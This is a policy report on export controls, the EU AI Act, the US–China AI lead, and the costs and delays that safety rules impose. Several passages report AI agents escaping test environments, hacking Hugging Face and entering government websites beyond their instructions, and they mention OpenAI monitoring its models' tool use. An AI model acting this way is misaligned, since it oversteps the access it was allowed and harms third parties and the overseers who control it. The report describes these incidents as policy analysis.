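| Status | Lifted by 1 July 2026 | Draft, with advance registration of some transfers |

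Under the draft, a dependent state would keep its access to Chinese AI services but might find it harder to get new models to run on its own machines. Only a locally run copy protects it from a later cut-off, since Beijing could order a company to close an internet service, as Washington did in June. Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that states relying on Chinese open-weight models were exposed to a change of policy in Beijing.

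The effect would depend on how quickly officials approve the simplified licences, as it does with China's minerals. The ministries cited the misuse and abuse of technology, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The revision is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

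### The European Union's AI Act under American pressure

The EU has gone further than most dependent states in regulating foreign AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document how the models work. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

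The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

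On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. A formal investigation would show whether the Commission is willing to confront companies whose models European businesses lost access to for 18 days in June.

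The US government has threatened the EU over its digital rules several times. In August 2025 Donald Trump promised tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Chip limits would disrupt Europe's computing much as a mineral ban disrupts its car factories. In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US Trade Representative named nine European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP and the French AI developer Mistral.

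Most of these complaints concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms. But American diplomats had also objected to the AI Act, and in the spring of 2025 they urged the Commission to drop its draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed softening the Act. The proposal would postpone the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and the duties on AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Developers of existing systems would have until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content.

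The Financial Times reported earlier that month that American technology companies and the Trump administration were putting heavy pressure on the Commission, and that it had discussed changes to the Act with American officials. The Commission maintained that its digital rules were not negotiable.

Causes within Europe are enough to explain the main delay. The organisations writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were far behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the law required. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's weak growth, called for a pause in September. The French and German governments backed a pause the day before the proposal.

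The choice of duties to postpone also suggests that European concerns drove the proposal. The high-risk rules burden many European companies, since employers, banks and manufacturers all use high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on time. If Trump's threats had driven the proposal, the Commission would more likely have postponed those duties. The extra time for marking AI-generated content helped American companies, and the code of practice came out about ten weeks late, but the Commission had European reasons for both.

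American pressure may have strengthened officials who already wanted a delay. The public evidence does not support a stronger claim, such as that the threats caused the delay. There is even less sign of Chinese influence on the Act. China's leverage over Europe works differently, as the Nexperia dispute shows.

### Nexperia

Carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips in autumn 2025 because of a dispute over who controlled the company. Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese firm that the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia when it took effect on 29 September 2025.

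A day later the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. The government said serious management failings threatened Europe's chip supply. Wingtech remained the owner and the factories kept running, although people often describe the intervention as a seizure. On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put a custodian in charge of almost all its shares.

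American officials told the Dutch government in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave for Nexperia to escape the restrictions, according to documents published by the court. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October, China banned exports of Nexperia's finished chips. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its chips to China for packaging, the last step before sale. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. China began to grant exemptions after the Busan summit, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

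The Dutch government acted to protect Europe's chip supply, but its decision made the supply worse for several weeks. Owning the design, the brand and the wafer factories did not help, because the last step, packaging, took place in Dongguan. Building a new packaging line would have taken far longer than the few weeks that carmakers' stocks lasted.

The minister conceded less than it appears when he gave up his own powers, because the court's decision stayed in force and the chief executive remained suspended. In terms of the model by Clayton and his co-authors, giving way was much less harmful to the Dutch government than closed car factories. The two halves of the company remained in dispute because the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant.

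None of this involved an AI rule. Nexperia makes diodes and transistors, which control electric currents in things like windscreen wipers, and the Dutch order concerned who ran the company. China was also responding to a foreign government taking powers over a Chinese-owned business, which is much more provocative than a safety test. The case shows that Beijing will cut off supplies of a cheap part to defend a Chinese company, and that a European government will then try to end the dispute. Beijing's mild response to the bans on DeepSeek suggests it would not do the same over a limit on Chinese AI models.

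### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government was in this position even though ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gives the country control over one of the tightest chokepoints in the world. Japanese companies lead in several other kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan are still China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

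The Netherlands and Japan have leverage over Beijing because they control exports of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 kinds of such equipment the same year.

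Both governments acted after long talks with Washington, so the chokepoints have mostly served American policy. ASML's best machines use a light source made in California, which gives the United States its own legal control over them. A Dutch threat to withhold machines from American chipmakers would also hurt ASML and raise the price of the chips that Europe must buy.

China put pressure on both the Netherlands and Japan. It announced its first export licence requirements for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on lithography machines. The Chinese government did not name the Netherlands, and it also had American chip controls to respond to. In 2026 China imposed controls on Japanese companies over Taiwan, despite Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment. A country that controls a chokepoint can retaliate, but a lithography ban,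 like other chip controls, works too slowly to protect its carmakers from a magnet ban.

Neither government appears to have used its position to ask for AI safety rules abroad. In principle they could attach conditions to the sale of chipmaking machines, for example that the chips go only to data centres that accept inspection. They would need American agreement, and ASML could hardly afford to lose any customer that refused.

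### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore have much less to bargain with, and the American rule of November 2026 affects them more than most countries. Both host large data centres that run American chips, often for Chinese customers. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, describe Malaysia as a critical point in the diversion of AI chips to China.

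Trade data give some support to American suspicion of Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though such gaps can also arise when countries classify goods or assign their origin differently.

A Malaysian operator is now subject to both parts of the November rule, the country licence for importing advanced chips and the limit on computing for Chinese companies. The limit applies to linked sites combined, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

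American companies operating abroad can import the latest AI chips without the country licence that local companies need, as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, so a customer in Kuala Lumpur that wants the latest chips may find it quickest to rent them from Amazon or Microsoft. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so operators can keep some of their Chinese business.

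The rule puts pressure on governments as well. Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as possible penalties. That pushes Malaysia and Singapore to police Chinese customers for Washington. Unlike the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how many chips either country could buy, the new rule lets American officials decide on each purchase by a local company.

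Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips, and in October it signed a trade agreement that committed it to match some American restrictions imposed for economic or national security. A month later China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had "grave concerns" about the agreement. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and buys much of the electronics made in Malaysia.

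Malaysian operators that cannot get a licence to keep providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing will have to stop or risk losing their supply of American chips. Malaysia's government cannot make a threat that would change Washington's decision, because Washington can direct the chips to other countries. Its best argument is that Nvidia and the American cloud companies also lose money when data centres in Johor stand empty.

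## What safety rules cost the country that adopts them

A rule that makes a country's own AI developers test their models gives foreign suppliers little reason to retaliate. Opponents of such a rule usually argue that the developers will lose time and money while rivals without one catch up.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said on television in June 2026 that the United States could lose the AI race to China if it had "an FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Sacks said the American lead was six to nine months, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

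Much of the American argument is about state laws. In November 2025 Donald Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill to create a national framework. Adam Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, told Congress that the United States needs such a framework to have enough computing power to compete with China. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Burgher Gray asked whether that state's AI law would burden American developers and leave foreign ones untouched.

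A safety rule immediately burdens the companies that hold the lead. A one-month delay uses up between 11 and 17 per cent of a lead of six to nine months. Lost time may compound, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones. If the rule prevents an accident, the rival country benefits too, without sharing the burden.

Many of the people who argue that safety rules help foreign rivals would profit from lighter rules. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes the race with China as a narrative that AI companies and their investors support with heavy lobbying. Their financial interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A rule could help foreign rivals if compliance takes money from research, testing delays releases, developers or investors move abroad, or customers switch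 to foreign models.

### What compliance costs

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York will start enforcing its similar RAISE Act in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

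Nobody has reliable figures for what these laws cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers only the costs to state agencies. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials admitted that there were no reliable calculations of the costs of the EU's AI Act, because most of it had not yet taken effect. They used an estimate from 2021 instead.

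Other estimates come from people arguing for a position. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter duties, published *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Rinehart (2025) opposed the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, and asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours compliance would take. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects higher academic estimates to support its case for automating compliance. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure that is much stricter than SB 53, because it would create a state commission that could delay the development of more capable models.

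| Rule | Estimated cost | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model | The Future Society | Uses Parliament's 2023 draft, not the final law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | About €10,000 per company, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks on some systems | European Commission | Assumes companies already follow standard procedures |
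| EU AI Act, some systems | Up to €400,000, or up to 17% of a system's cost | *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* | Upper limits |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Rinehart | Language models' guesses about a bill that New York later amended |
| Proposed California commission | Fees of up to 0.5% of a company's California revenue a year | Legislative Analyst's Office | Leaves out the company's own compliance work |

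The Future Society's estimate for the largest models shows how the percentages work. The researchers assumed that the developer of a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations would hire extra testers at San Francisco salaries, fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Internal testing | €644,042 |
| Outside testing | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 |
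| Total | €1,414,243 |

They put the investment needed to build such a model at €1,992,524,559.

1,414,243 ÷ 1,992,524,559 ≈ 0.0007 = 0.07 per cent

This percentage is low partly because the investment includes buying the chips, which the developer can use again for later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model of the same size at about $100 million, and the same compliance work comes to roughly 1.5 per cent of that. At an assumed $500 an hour, the 2,810 hours Rinehart estimates would cost $1.4 million, or 1.4 per cent of $100 million. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so the share should fall over time if compliance costs stay about the same.

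The same fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, The Future Society's total is about €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment. Burgher Gray pointed out that the RAISE Act as first passed would have covered models that cost as little as $5 million to make, if their developers had trained them on a larger model's output. The €824,000 would be between a sixth and a fifth of that. The gap between estimates of 0.07 per cent and 17 per cent probably arises mostly because the higher ones are for much cheaper systems. This suggests that a rule limited to the largest developers would cost a country little, but one that also covered start-ups could put some of them out of business.

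Official estimates of compliance work may be too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* compares the state's estimate for a California rule about risk assessments with estimates from language models. The state estimated 120 hours of work in the first year, while two of the models estimated 400 to 580. Neither the state nor the models had records of real compliance work to draw on, so the comparison mainly shows how uncertain all these figures are.

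Uncertainty about how to comply raises costs. The Commission surveyed 44 companies that had volunteered to follow the AI Act early. A fifth of those who answered expected their costs to be at least 80 per cent higher if the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. This matters more when a law applies more widely. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would have covered ordinary users of AI as well as developers. The state's official analysis found that it could cost state agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*.

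Large developers already do some of what frontier safety laws require, which reduces the extra cost of those laws. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties, and it partly overlaps with the safety framework the company already had. AI may reduce the cost further by taking over much of the paperwork. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This would weaken the trade-off between safety and innovation, though they do not claim it would disappear. Automation also can't shorten waiting periods set by law.

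Technical safeguards cost far more than documents. In August 2026 OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models whenever they use tools during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. A developer that monitored a quarter of its computing this way would need 5 per cent more computing in total. OpenAI adopted the monitoring voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require it. A law that did would cost developers much more than any estimate for existing laws, unless they already monitored their models this way.

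### Delayed releases

OpenAI's releases in 2026 give the best evidence on delay, although no AI safety law caused the delays. The company postponed its GPT-5.6 models because the US government was worried about cybersecurity. It launched them on 9 July, a few weeks late (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's own safety framework required the slowdown. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this type of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a small group of organisations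 and promised it to paying customers within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

That first release came 27 days after the announcement. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and the model may not have been ready on 7 August.

In September the company stopped training its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites. Training resumed on 1 October. On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

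| Event in 2026 | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 postponed | OpenAI, after government concerns | A few weeks |
| Reinforcement learning paused, August | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed | OpenAI | At most about 27 days to first release |
| Training of top models paused, September | OpenAI | About 11 days |

A pause in training delays every model that follows, but a month-long review of a finished model need not delay the next one if the developer keeps training it. OpenAI both held back a finished model and paused training in August, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. An analyst in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) thought the company was releasing models more slowly than its rivals and the developers of open-weight models, but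 did not count the releases.

OpenAI's pauses probably understate how far a national rule would set a country back. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic kept working in August, arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. One American company could therefore keep the country's lead while another waited. A law would delay both, and only foreign developers would gain. However, a law that required testing would rarely stop all work for weeks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no waiting period before release, so they should cause almost no delay. An FDA for AI would cause a lot of delay if officials took months to approve each model.

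### Developers and investment that move away

Whether a developer can escape a rule by moving depends on what makes the rule apply to it. The RAISE Act applies to companies that do business in New York, so a developer that moves its offices to Texas or Singapore still has to comply if it wants New York customers. The proposed California commission would instead regulate large companies that do substantial AI research in California, so a company could escape the commission's rules by moving its researchers out of the state.

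The California proposal would give companies good reason to consider that. Besides charging annual fees, it would allow fines of up to 20 per cent of a company's California revenue and prison terms of two to six years for executives who wilfully break certain rules. The Legislative Analyst's Office said companies might change their research and investment plans in response, which would affect the state's tax revenue. It called the effect uncertain and did not estimate its size.

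A developer that moved from California to Texas would take jobs and tax revenue out of California, but it would not weaken the United States in a race with China. Only a move abroad could do that, and the developer would still depend on American chips, which are subject to US government licences wherever they are. Relocation is therefore the weakest part of the argument against American rules. It is a more serious worry for Europe, where a developer can move to the United States and keep the same suppliers.

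Companies may also withhold products from a market instead of relocating. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the European Union a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation there. The dispute was mainly about privacy law. The decision hurt European users and companies that wanted to build on the model, but hardly affected Meta's competitive position.

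The patchwork of state laws is a smaller problem than Trump implies in demanding one standard, at least for frontier models. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The main remaining difference is that New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's as well, though contradictory laws across fifty states would be a bigger problem.

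### Customers who switch

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the closest thing to an experiment on customers switching suppliers. Customers lost two leading American models for at least 18 days, while much cheaper Chinese open-weight models were available.

Some companies were using Chinese models around the time of the withdrawal, according to a CNBC report summarised in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). They included Coinbase, Shopify and the start-up Lindy, whose head had moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek. The investor Marc Andreessen criticised the timing of the American restrictions.

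But the report gives cost as the reason for Lindy's move, and it does not say that any of the three companies had been using the withdrawn models. Nobody appears to have published a count of customers before and after 12 June. OpenRouter's usage figures cannot replace such a count, because they cover developers who choose among many models and care a lot about price, and the shift towards Chinese models may have begun well before June.

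The withdrawal was also much harsher than any safety law in force, because it removed the product completely. A business's decision to switch when its software stopped working is weak evidence of how customers would react to a model that arrived three weeks late with a published safety report.

Compliance costs are too small to explain the price differences between American and Chinese models. In the AI Security Institute's comparison, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If compliance raised Anthropic's costs by 1.5 per cent and the company passed the full increase on to customers, a $12.50 task would cost $12.69. A customer already paying so much more for the American model would not leave over another 19 cents.

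### Medicines, privacy and pollution

Economists have studied the effects of regulation in other industries for much longer, and some of what they found supports the critics.

Drug approval is the closest parallel to what Sacks was warning about. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half afterwards, and blamed the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain in those years, though by less. The law therefore probably caused a substantial part of the drop, but not all of it.

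The American drug industry nevertheless remained the largest in the world, partly because the FDA's rules also bind foreign companies that sell in the United States. The rules therefore gave foreign drugs no advantage in the industry's biggest market. But a government cannot stop people from downloading an unapproved open-weight model the way customs officers can stop an unapproved pill, so an approval system for AI would delay American models more reliably than Chinese ones.

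Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent in the law's first week. Google's share of that market rose, because the sites mostly dropped smaller suppliers.

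These results are a poor guide to frontier safety laws. The privacy law applied to every business that handled Europeans' data, including app makers with a single employee. SB 53, by contrast, places its main duties on a handful of companies that can spend $100 million on training one model. The results do carry over to wider rules, such as the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They also show that a law meant to restrain large companies can strengthen them. The Commission, quoting Mario Draghi's report, accepted that the accumulation of European rules had sometimes hurt competitiveness. It expects that its proposals to simplify all of its digital laws, including the AI Act, will save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025).

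Pollution rules offer the best evidence on relocation. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that from 1972 to 1987, American counties that had to cut air pollution under the Clean Air Act lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties that did not. Some of those jobs moved to less regulated counties, so the national loss was smaller. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed studies of many countries and found that strict environmental rules reduce trade, jobs and investment in the most polluting industries, but the effects are small compared with those of other costs, such as wages and distance from customers. They also found that such rules encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, though usually not enough to offset the cost of the rules.

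Electricity, chips and skilled staff probably matter to an AI developer as wages do to a steelmaker. A safety law that costs 1 per cent of a training budget will rarely determine where a company builds its data centres.

### China's own AI rules

China also imposes safety rules on its AI developers, so the argument about losing ground rests on a false assumption. Under regulations in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

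*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay carried by the New York State Senate, counters critics of state laws by pointing out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has kept catching up anyway.

Supporters of lighter rules can reply that the Chinese rules have a different purpose. Officials check whether a chatbot's answers respect "core socialist values", which has little to do with whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to models a company uses only for its own research or offers only abroad. No Chinese rule limits how much computing a company may use for training.

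A rule's purpose makes little difference to the burden it puts on developers, but its scope matters more. Testing thousands of answers for political content and waiting for official approval before launch takes staff time and delays release, just as testing for hacking ability does. However, a Chinese developer can finish its research and publish abroad while it waits for approval at home. A developer under an American rule on training would not have that option.

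China's progress also has other causes, including smuggled chips and, US officials allege, the copying of American models. Nobody knows how quickly its developers would have advanced without the rules. But the Chinese example shows that a country can require approval before public launch and still have some of the world's best AI developers. It offers much less evidence about rules that would limit the training of powerful models, because China has not tried them.

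### Trust and accidents

Some conservatives also reject the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, and that people need a reason to trust AI before they adopt it. A hospital or a bank might well prefer a tested model, since it would be responsible for the model's mistakes.

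There is little evidence yet that safety rules help a country's AI developers by making customers trust them. Developers on OpenRouter have chosen models whose makers the US government accuses of theft, so they don't seem to be paying for trust in the maker. The existing laws may also do too little to create trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that making developers publish their safety plans is not enough when several of them report that their models could help with biological weapons. SB 53 is cheap partly because it requires so little, so its low cost doesn't show that a more protective law would also be cheap.

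A better reply to the critics is that accidents can slow a developer more than a rule does. The August pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate. That is roughly three to ten times what The Future Society estimated for all the compliance work on a very large model. The company also lost two weeks of reinforcement learning and had to rebuild much of its research environment. A rule requiring OpenAI to isolate such tests properly would have cost less than the accident, if the rule had worked.

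A serious accident could damage a whole industry much more than safety rules would. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors, and from September 2013 to August 2015 it generated no nuclear power. A country that wants to keep its AI industry has reason to prevent an accident that would turn voters against it.

A country's own safety rules can only partly protect its AI companies from the backlash to an accident. Germany closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan, although German reactors had not failed. An AI disaster caused by a foreign developer could likewise lead to harsh restrictions on careful companies at home. This gives the leading developers an interest in rules that also bind their foreign competitors. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when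 development should slow or stop, even if that holds back its own models.

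## Whether a technical lead makes safety rules affordable

No agreement binds American and Chinese AI developers to the same safety rules. Without one, a country that makes its own developers slow down can expect its rivals to gain on it. A country that starts well ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, and some supporters of chip controls want a lead partly for that reason.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) defend a deliberate slowdown among American companies "so we have more time for safety and security work" in a world where Washington and Beijing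 reach no deal.

If the threat of a rare-earth magnet shortage pushes the United States to loosen its chip controls, its technical lead will shrink, and it may then drop a testing requirement that Beijing never objected to. Triolo opposes the chip controls but agrees that China's leverage will last, and he expects its rare-earth licensing to "constrain U.S. action targeting China for a decade".

### How far ahead the United States is

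Researchers usually measure the American lead over China by working out how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's evaluator, both do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91 per cent.

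From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In spring 2026, CAISI found a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, trailed by six months overall and four months in hacking.

The British evaluators measure only hacking. For its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and also tested the models on simulated networks. It did little to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Moonshot model from October did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from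 June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Other measures show a much smaller lead or none. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Converting this figure into months would require knowing how fast the scores were rising. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

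The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that the earlier Kimi K3 was 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score. The analyst treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of it.

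Chinese models also do worse on tests their developers cannot see in advance. When CAISI tested two models on a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, so the private result is probably the better guide to their ability.

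| Measure | Chinese models | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | All, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Everyday usefulness | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 months | scaling01 |
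| Hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | About 4 months | UK AISI |

All these figures measure how long ago the leading companies were at the rival's current level. A government that wants to use its lead to make room for safety rules needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the level its own companies have now, which can be longer. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points, in early 2026. It also found that the leading score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. The gap is most likely longer by this second measure because American models improved suddenly that spring. After such a jump, the leaders were at the rival's level only a few months ago, but the rival has much further to go to catch up.

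scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 scored 155.5 in July and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, scored about 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so the missing 5.5 points would take 4.8 months. Adding the 3.3 months that had already passed since April gives a lead of about eight months, close to the 8.6 that scaling01 got from a fitted trend. On that trend, Moonshot would catch up with Mythos Preview around 23 December. In hacking it seems to have done so by October, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later Anthropic model.

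American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their true lead is probably longer than comparisons of public models show. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead in general ability, but the evidence fits anything from about four months to nearly a year.

### How quickly a rule uses up the lead

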